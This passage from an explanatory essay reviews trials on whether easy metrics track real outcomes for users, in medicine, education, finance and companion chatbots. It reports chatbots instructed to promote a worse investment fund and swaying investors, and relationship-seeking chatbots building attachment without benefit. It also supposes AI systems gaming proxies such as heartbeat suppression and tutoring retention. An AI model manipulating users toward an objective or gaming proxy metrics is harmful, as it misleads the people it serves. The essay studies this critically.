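where L is the final effect and τ sets the speed. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5% immediately, but users gradually learn to click 8% less, with τ at 60 days. After two weeks, they have learned only about a fifth of this, and the company sees revenue up by 3%. In the end, revenue is down by 3%. Google used its results to halve the number of advertisements on mobile searches, because it expected to earn at least as much in the long run.

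For some changes, even a two-month experiment is too short to show the full effect. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, the effects of advertising after a year could be more than double those after two months.

### Testing a short-term measure against a later outcome

Medical researchers faced this problem before technology companies did. Patients in a trial may take years to die or recover, so researchers often use a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, which they can measure within weeks.

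In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. Once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment she received should tell you nothing more about her eventual outcome. In symbols,

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

where Y is the later outcome, S is the surrogate and A is the treatment. This asks for much more than a correlation between S and Y. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate, and no hidden factor may influence both of them.

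The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known example of a surrogate failing this test. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them. CAST randomly assigned 1,498 patients, in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, to take that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

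This is the surrogate paradox. The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could themselves cause fatal rhythms. An AI system rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have readily prescribed these drugs, and every check of its patients' heart traces would have seemed to show that the treatment was working.

The same thing can happen with a product. If an app sends more notifications, visits may rise this week because people respond to them, but growing irritation may lead people to delete the app months later.

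Any single measure is likely to miss some of a treatment's effect, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*. It uses historical data with both early and late outcomes, and data from a recent experiment with only early outcomes.

index = average later outcome among past people with the same early results and background

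estimated long-term effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

Suppose a budgeting app wants to know how a new design will affect people's savings after five years. In its records, users who saved at least $100 in their first month had $3,000 after five years, and the others had $1,000. In an experiment, the new design raises the share who save $100 in the first month from 40% to 50%. Multiplying this 10-point increase by the $2,000 difference in savings gives an estimated effect of $200 per user.

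*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. The first is that the groups in the experiment differ systematically only in the design, which random assignment ensures. The second is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the early measures together. It would fail if the new design nagged people into saving by running up credit card debt, because an early deposit would no longer mean what it used to. The third is that early results predict later ones in the same way in both sets of data, which would fail if the records came from years when interest rates were much higher.

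The second assumption could also be wrong because people who save in their first month may earn more. They would then have more money after five years under any design. Early saving would account for only part of the $2,000 difference, and the true effect of the design would be smaller than $200.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme that randomly assigned people to training and followed them for nine years. They could have estimated the effect on average employment over the nine years from only the first year and a half of employment data, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results. This is encouraging, but the case was fairly easy because early employment is part of the nine-year average they wanted to predict.

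Netflix has tested this kind of index most extensively. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 past experiments to compare the conclusions the index would have given from 14 days of data with those from 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time. But most product changes have no detectable effect, and agreement is easy in those cases. Among the changes that had clearly succeeded by day 63, the index identified 79% in one analysis and 65% in another.

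A surrogate can also stop predicting long-term outcomes when a company optimizes for it. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a platform whose past data link activity on day 7 with activity on day 60. If the platform sent everyone a notification every seventh day, it would raise day-7 activity without affecting day-60 activity. Participants agreed that an index works well only for changes like the ones it was built from, so an index based on notification experiments may mislead a team changing the ranking. They also agreed that companies need to run at least some long experiments to validate an index.

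Teams stop a test early when the results look terrible, so long experiments mostly cover changes that seemed fine at the start. These experiments therefore provide the least evidence about serious harm, where users most need it, and an index trained on them is based on few examples of it.

### Retention as a sign of value

Platforms have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. They say they aim for *retention*, meaning that people keep coming back for months and years, rather than clicks, which are easy to get with tricks. Retention is a better target, they argue, because somebody who gets nothing out of a product will eventually leave it.

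In the experiments on clickbait and notifications, the version that was worse for users gained activity at first and lost it later. Microsoft found a similar pattern when it deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. They worked harder to finish each task, which might have looked like engagement, but gradually came back less often. A company that judged its products by two-year retention would therefore avoid many changes that annoy users.

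But a return visit is weak evidence of how much a user benefits from an app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a woman watching videos comes back as long as her net benefit is above zero. She returns whether that benefit is 5 or 0.1, so retention can stay the same while she loses almost everything she used to get from the app. Retention also reflects only how the app compares with her next-best alternative. If all her friends make their plans on Instagram, she may keep using it to avoid being lonely, even though she'd prefer a world in which none of them used it.

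The model also favors platforms by assuming that people always make a considered decision to open the app. If habit brings people back as well as keeping them there, a return visit may not show any benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when experimenters got people to stop using social media, those people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. That is hard to explain if people return because the product is good for them.

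None of the long-run platform results above includes a direct measure of how users' lives went. The long-term outcomes that Sigerson and colleagues discuss are business outcomes, such as the number of daily users after six months. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checks its surrogate index against 18 months of revenue. A company could validate such an index perfectly against revenue without learning anything about users' welfare.

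Retention is an even worse guide for many domain-specific systems, because success can end the relationship. A pupil who has mastered algebra stops needing the tutor, so a tutoring company that trained its software to maximise retention would reward it when pupils never quite finish. Similarly, someone who has paid off her debts closes the debt-advice app. Conversely, a client may leave her pension with a mediocre adviser for thirty years because moving it is a nuisance.

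American states have argued in court that some people return to social media because they can't easily stop. In August 2026, days into a trial, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case in which states accused it of hiding findings that its apps were addictive. Meta (2026) said it had reached agreement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

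The money indicates how seriously Meta took the risk of losing. The case ended before a verdict, so it produced no finding that the apps harmed anyone.

*Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day, shut them out between midnight and 6 a.m., hide likes from them and turn off their notifications at night by default. Meta must also offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Most of these terms limit what the ranking formula can achieve without changing the formula itself, much as a cap on variance limits a portfolio program that would otherwise maximise returns.

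The limits may hardly affect the number of people who use at least one of Meta's apps each day, which Meta has long reported to its shareholders. A teenager who looks at Instagram for a minute counts the same as one who stays for six hours. Meta could therefore keep to every limit and still judge its teams by whether teenagers open the app the next day.

The age limit offers a way to test the platforms' reply that people keep using Instagram because it benefits them. If that is true, 17-year-olds who lose an hour or two of use a day should end up slightly worse off than 18-year-olds who don't. Researchers could ask both groups about their sleep, mood and friendships. They couldn't separate the effect of the time limit from the effects of hidden likes and silent notifications, but they would be comparing use with welfare rather than with further use.

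## Trials and field studies that measured outcomes for patients, students, investors and companion users

Most long-term results that platforms have published concern activity and revenue. Some researchers in medicine, education and finance have measured outcomes for the people an AI system served, such as whether a missed cancer was found later or whether a pupil could solve equations alone.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

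In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening supported by AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

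In the first results, radiologists using the software found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. They did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5% of women.

Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that patients benefit, so the trial's primary outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last one). Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the mammogram.

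*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI (a ratio of 0.88), but the difference could be due to chance. The rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 women, and if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI could have reduced interval cancers by about a third or increased them by nearly a fifth.

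The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, and the top of the confidence interval was below the corresponding limit of 1.20. The result is useful because the software saved radiologists so much work. Whether the margin was strict enough is partly a question of values. An 18% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened, which a health service might or might not accept in exchange for the radiologists' time.

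Some results suggest a real improvement. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48), or of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively, and each difference could be due to chance.

The trial also found that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and this difference is statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

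338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found, rather than from the 11 fewer that appeared later (interval cancers). Without that reduction, the AI group would have had 93 interval cancers and a sensitivity of 78.4%. Software that found many harmless cancers would therefore also score well on this measure.

The same figures are not yet enough to determine how much overdiagnosis there was. Because assignment was random, the two groups probably started with about the same number of cancers, but doctors have diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The usual method would probably have found some of the additional 65 at the next screening, but others might never have caused symptoms. The AI group had 23 more *in situ* cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and in some women never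 do. If the extra cancers were just found earlier, the comparison group should catch up over later rounds of screening, whereas a lasting gap would be evidence of overdiagnosis.

Comparing deaths would take even longer, because few women die of breast cancer within two years of screening. Even a trial of this size would need many more years of follow-up to detect a difference.

### What other medical trials measured

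MASAI is unusual in measuring an outcome beyond detection. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of software that reads images taken at the bedside or in local clinics. The studies covered about 78,000 patients, and the median sensitivity was 93.6%. Three studies measured only accuracy, 13 measured something about the process of care, such as time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did with the result, but none measured what happened to the patients.

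Heart medicine has more trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 randomised trials, 22 of which reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Most of these measures were again about process. In one trial, for example, AI guidance helped people capture a standard ultrasound view of the heart 28 seconds faster. About two thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year.

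A few trials did measure patients' health, with encouraging results. In one, 357 people with an irregular heartbeat had a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue. When software helped choose the areas, the irregular rhythm returned at a 70% lower rate over the next year. Ong and colleagues also pooled trials of software that supports decisions based on images, and found 26% fewer major cardiac events (confidence interval 4% to 42% fewer). However, they rate the certainty of all their pooled results as low or very low.

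The largest trial in the review covered 1.55 million patients, 92% of the review's total, and tested training British clinics to use a stethoscope with built-in AI. The clinics that received the training recorded no more new diagnoses of heart failure than the others. That doesn't mean the stethoscope was inaccurate, since it can't detect heart failure if doctors don't use it.

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of hospital systems that support doctors' decisions. In one, a language model didn't improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians working on standardised cases. The other eight involved real patients, and the systems consistently improved processes, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of them weren't randomised.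 One of those three compared patients according to how their doctors responded to a sepsis alert. Doctors who respond promptly may also be more attentive in other ways, or less busy that day, so their patients might have done better even without the software.

One small randomised trial in the same review found that both a process and an outcome improved. Emergency doctors received an automated sepsis warning, and a pharmacist was notified at the same time. Patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and over the following 28 days they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5.

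In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) found only two trials with outcomes that matter directly to patients, one on childhood asthma and one on physiotherapy for muscle and joint pain. Neither showed a benefit, and in the physiotherapy trial one measure of patients' functioning favoured usual care.

Trials can easily miss a real benefit. Taj and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both include a trial in which software read the electrocardiograms of 22,641 patients and flagged people whose hearts might be pumping weakly. The software raised new diagnoses from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients, or five more per 1,000. Suppose treatment saved one in 20 of the additional people diagnosed. Among the roughly 11,000 patients in the AI group, there would be about three fewer deaths, far too few for the trial to distinguish from chance.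 The lack of proven benefit is therefore weak evidence that these tools don't work, but it does mean that hospitals buying them are mostly relying on a link between process and health that nobody has tested for the tool they are buying.

### Maths practice with and without safeguards

Schools can measure outcomes much sooner than hospitals, because pupils can take an exam the same day they use a chatbot. In a 2025 study, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic. The pupils then practised problems with whatever help the researchers had assigned to their class, and took an exam on the same material without help.

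One group used an ordinary chatbot that would answer any question. Another used a tutoring version instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also supplied that version with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. A third group had only their books and notes.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
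|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer, which raised their practice scores but gave them less practice at solving problems. A company that judged its software by how many exercises pupils got right would have rated both versions highly.

The tutoring version avoided most of the harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did only about as well on the exam as pupils who had no chatbot. Practice scores are therefore misleading even for a well-designed tutor, because they measure what the pupil and the software can do together.

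Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done on the exam, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The two chatbots in the experiment differed in more than one way, so the results can't show which safeguard mattered. The ordinary chatbot got only about half the problems right, while the tutoring version had the solutions in its instructions. Some of the difference in exam results may come from the tutoring version's hints and some from its correct information. Models available in 2026 would make far fewer mistakes at school mathematics, but they wouldn't necessarily do less harm, since pupils might copy their answers even more readily. The exams took place straight after practice, so they don't measure what pupils remembered a month later.

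Other trials have found that AI can improve learning. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one topic through an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Tests before and after each lesson showed that students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor. Its designers had built it to take students through a problem one step at a time and had given it worked solutions.

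A Stanford team led by Rose Wang gave AI to tutors rather than pupils. Their software suggested what human tutors might say next to struggling children, in a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the software passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. The gain was small, but it was in what children could do by themselves. Tutors with the software also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

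These trials suggest a fairly simple objective for a tutoring system, which is how well pupils solve new problems without help, preferably after a delay. Measuring this costs less than measuring medical outcomes. However, the company has to interrupt pupils with tests, which they may like less than getting everything right with help.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Financial outcomes can take decades to appear, but an experimenter can set up a choice in which one option is better whatever the market does. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did this with two imaginary index funds. Each participant first chose an amount between 15 and 100 to invest in each of six rounds. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. If x is the amount invested per round, the final value of the investment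 is proportional to

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee)

| Fund | Investing 50 per round | Investing 100 per round |
|---|---|---|
| A: purchase fee 2, management fee 9% | 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 |
| B: purchase fee 6, management fee 3% | 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 |

Fund A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 per round, and fund B for anyone who invests more. The index multiplies both results equally, so the better fund gives the higher result in every market, and the researchers could tell which choice was right without knowing a person's attitude to risk.

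The experiment had 3,700 participants, 2,300 of them investors. The rest played advisers or a bank. Some investors chose alone, and others talked to an adviser with an incentive or an instruction to promote one fund, which the researchers picked at random. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The table gives the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
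|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated affiliation | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Human without financial training | 80.1 | 48.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly. The same chatbot could raise this figure by more than 20 points or lower it by almost 30, depending on one instruction. It had more influence than the human advisers in both directions. In a smaller test, professional financial advisers did better than untrained advisers but still had less influence than the chatbot.

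When Greubel and colleagues asked the model to identify the better fund, it did so 99% of the time. An auditor who tested only its financial knowledge would have missed the problem, which was the objective it had been given. Schwab's cash allocations also cost its clients money because of the objective behind them.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot were told that the bank could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but this made no measurable difference. Like the experiment in which a warning banner did little to reduce a flattering chatbot's influence, this result is evidence that disclosure is weak protection. The disclosure didn't say which fund paid the bonus, and a more specific one, such as "we earn more if you choose fund B", might make customers harder to persuade. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly labelling products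 as sponsored didn't significantly reduce the effect of a chatbot promoting them.

At the experiment's exchange rate, picking the wrong fund cost someone who invested 100 per round about 6 pence on average, and never much more for anyone else. With so little to gain from working out the answer, people may have followed the chatbot more readily than they would with a pension. However, people choosing real funds also face small fee differences that look unimportant but add up over decades.

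The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports results by investment size. Among people who invested larger amounts, more than 87% chose correctly alone, but fewer than half did so after misleading advice from a chatbot. Among those who invested less, only about 28% chose correctly alone, and good advice raised this to more than 74%. The university concludes that biased AI can mislead even financially capable people. The larger investors did have better financial knowledge on average, but there is a simpler explanation for much of the gap in accuracy without advice. Most people in both groups (about 87% of the larger investors and 72% of the smaller ones) chose the fund with the lower management fee, which was the right choice only for larger investments. Many of the larger investors may therefore have been right by luck, which would make them easier to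 mislead.

### An assistant used with real portfolios

The index-fund experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to mislead, but it provides little evidence of how ordinary assistants affect investors. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) examines that effect using data from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions to the assistant's answers and the investors' subsequent trades. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), by Baldinger's doctoral supervisor, reports that the data include investors' linked accounts at other institutions. This matters because someone might hold risky shares in one account and an index fund in another.

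Baldinger's main outcome is *return loss*, the expected return an investor gives up by being poorly diversified, given how much risk she takes. One can write it as

return loss = μₘ × (σₚ / σₘ) − μₚ

where μ is expected return above the rate on cash, σ is the standard deviation of returns, p is the investor's portfolio and m is a diversified index fund. Suppose the index fund is expected to earn 6 points more than cash, with a standard deviation of 16%. An investor holds some cash and a few technology shares, with an expected return 3.4 points above cash and a standard deviation of 12%. She could have had the same risk by putting three quarters of her money in the index fund and leaving the rest in cash, and would then have expected 4.5 points. Her return loss is 1.1 points.

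Baldinger used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design to compare people who started using the assistant at different times. Suppose one investor starts in January and another in July. Between those months, the change in the second investor's portfolio is an estimate of how the first's would have changed without the assistant. If the first investor's return loss falls by 0.6 points and the second's by 0.2, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.4 points.

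On average, adopting the assistant reduced return loss by 0.43 percentage points. Investment in index funds rose by 7.6 points relative to individual shares. Return loss fell most, by 1.01 percentage points, for the investors whose portfolios had been least diversified. On $100,000, an extra 0.43% a year is $430. If the improvement lasted for thirty years and the portfolio would otherwise have earned 6% a year, the investor would end up with about 13% more.

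This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can improve people's real investments, but the design has an important weakness because investors chose when to start using the assistant. Someone who had just decided to sort out their finances might have opened the assistant for that reason, and would have bought an index fund anyway. Comparing them with people who started later doesn't remove this problem, because the later starters may not have made the same decision yet. A platform could avoid it by offering the assistant to a random half of its customers first.

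Return loss is also an estimate of what investors can expect, not a record of what they earned. It doesn't measure whether the amount of risk suits the investor, so a retired client with far too much in shares could have a return loss of zero. People who link all their accounts to a wealth-management service probably care more about their finances than most, so the effect could be different for others. Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for the company with no financial interest in it.

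The quality of a model's investment advice seems to depend a lot on what people ask. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several language models for stock recommendations every day. The models recommended undiversified portfolios, mainly of companies in the news, and these didn't earn significantly more than one would expect from the kinds of shares in them. An investor who asks whether her portfolio is too concentrated may therefore get good advice. But if she asks for five shares to buy, a system whose objective is to answer the question as asked will name five, which will serve her badly.

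*The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment with 374 people in which access to a chatbot made them more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. That doesn't necessarily benefit them. Many households would be better off with some shares, but the paper also found that chatbots strengthened people's tendency to look for confirmation of what they already believed.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

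Companion chatbots, such as Replika, act as a friend or partner. Their makers can easily measure how long users talk to them, and the obvious outcome to compare with that time is whether users become less lonely.

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but this doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. Suppose loneliness is scored from 0 to 100, and people who score 60 talk to a companion for an hour a day while people who score 30 hardly use one. If the companion lowers the heavy users' score to 55, they are still 25 points lonelier than the light users. A survey would find a strong link between use and loneliness even though the chatbot had helped.

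In a four-week experiment published in 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so that finding is only a correlation. The assignments had fairly small effects. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also tended to be less emotionally dependent. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

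Experiments that compared AI companions with alternatives have found short-term benefits. De Freitas and colleagues reported that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, about as much as after talking to another person and more than after watching YouTube videos. They also found that loneliness fell over a week of daily use. The immediate effect on mood seems real, but a week is too short to tell whether the chatbot replaces friends.

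Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran longer trials with more than 3,500 people in Britain. They altered a language model internally to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and each person talked to one version over four weeks. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more at first, but this appeal declined even as they grew more attached to them and more interested in having AI companions in future. A month of use produced no detectable improvement in people's psychological or social health.

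The trial's result resembles the model of the user who keeps watching videos that no longer do her any good, but it is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which chatbot people got. A company that judged the chatbots by attachment or intention to return would have preferred the relationship-seeking versions. The trial doesn't show that these versions did lasting harm, and severely isolated people might benefit more than the average participant.

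In a British trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal matter such as their health or career, or casually. Three quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was no higher than that of the people who had chatted casually. The rate at which people followed the advice therefore didn't indicate any benefit that the researchers could measure, although it is an attractive metric for developers because it seems to show that the advice was useful.

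### How often the proxy and the outcome moved together

Several of these randomised trials measured both something that a developer could easily optimise and something closer to welfare.

| Trial | Easier measure | Outcome closer to welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warnings | Antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner | 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital |
| MASAI | 29% more cancers found | No clear change in interval cancers |
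| Tutoring chatbot | Practice scores 127% higher | No clear change in exam scores |
| Relationship-seeking chatbot | More attachment to the chatbot | No clear change in psychological or social health |
| Ordinary chatbot for maths | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |

The proxy and the outcome clearly improved together in one of the five trials and moved in opposite directions in another. In the other three, the proxy rose and the outcome didn't detectably change. Of these, MASAI is less discouraging than the tutoring chatbot trial. Its result is compatible with a worthwhile reduction in interval cancers, and the software also saved a great deal of work. The tutoring chatbot more than doubled practice scores, so exam scores would probably have improved at least somewhat if the practice scores measured learning.

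Researchers tend to measure both the proxy and the outcome when they suspect a gap between them, and a trial in which everything improves may attract less attention outside its field, so the one-in-five figure is not an estimate of how often proxies work. The medical reviews suggest the opposite problem as well, since most studies measure only the proxy and nobody knows what they would have found about outcomes.

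Users' approval can also reflect the quality of advice. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied investors' questions to one of China's largest AI platforms, more than 1.7 million of them according to HEC Paris. Answers with more accurate trading signals tended to get more positive feedback, and investors who received them were more likely to keep using the system. This is a correlation, and experienced investors might both ask better questions and stay longer. But it makes sense that ratings would work better here than in most fields, because an investor can compare a prediction with the share price within days, whereas a pupil doesn't find out what she failed to learn until the exam and a woman treated for a harmless cancer never finds out that it was harmless.
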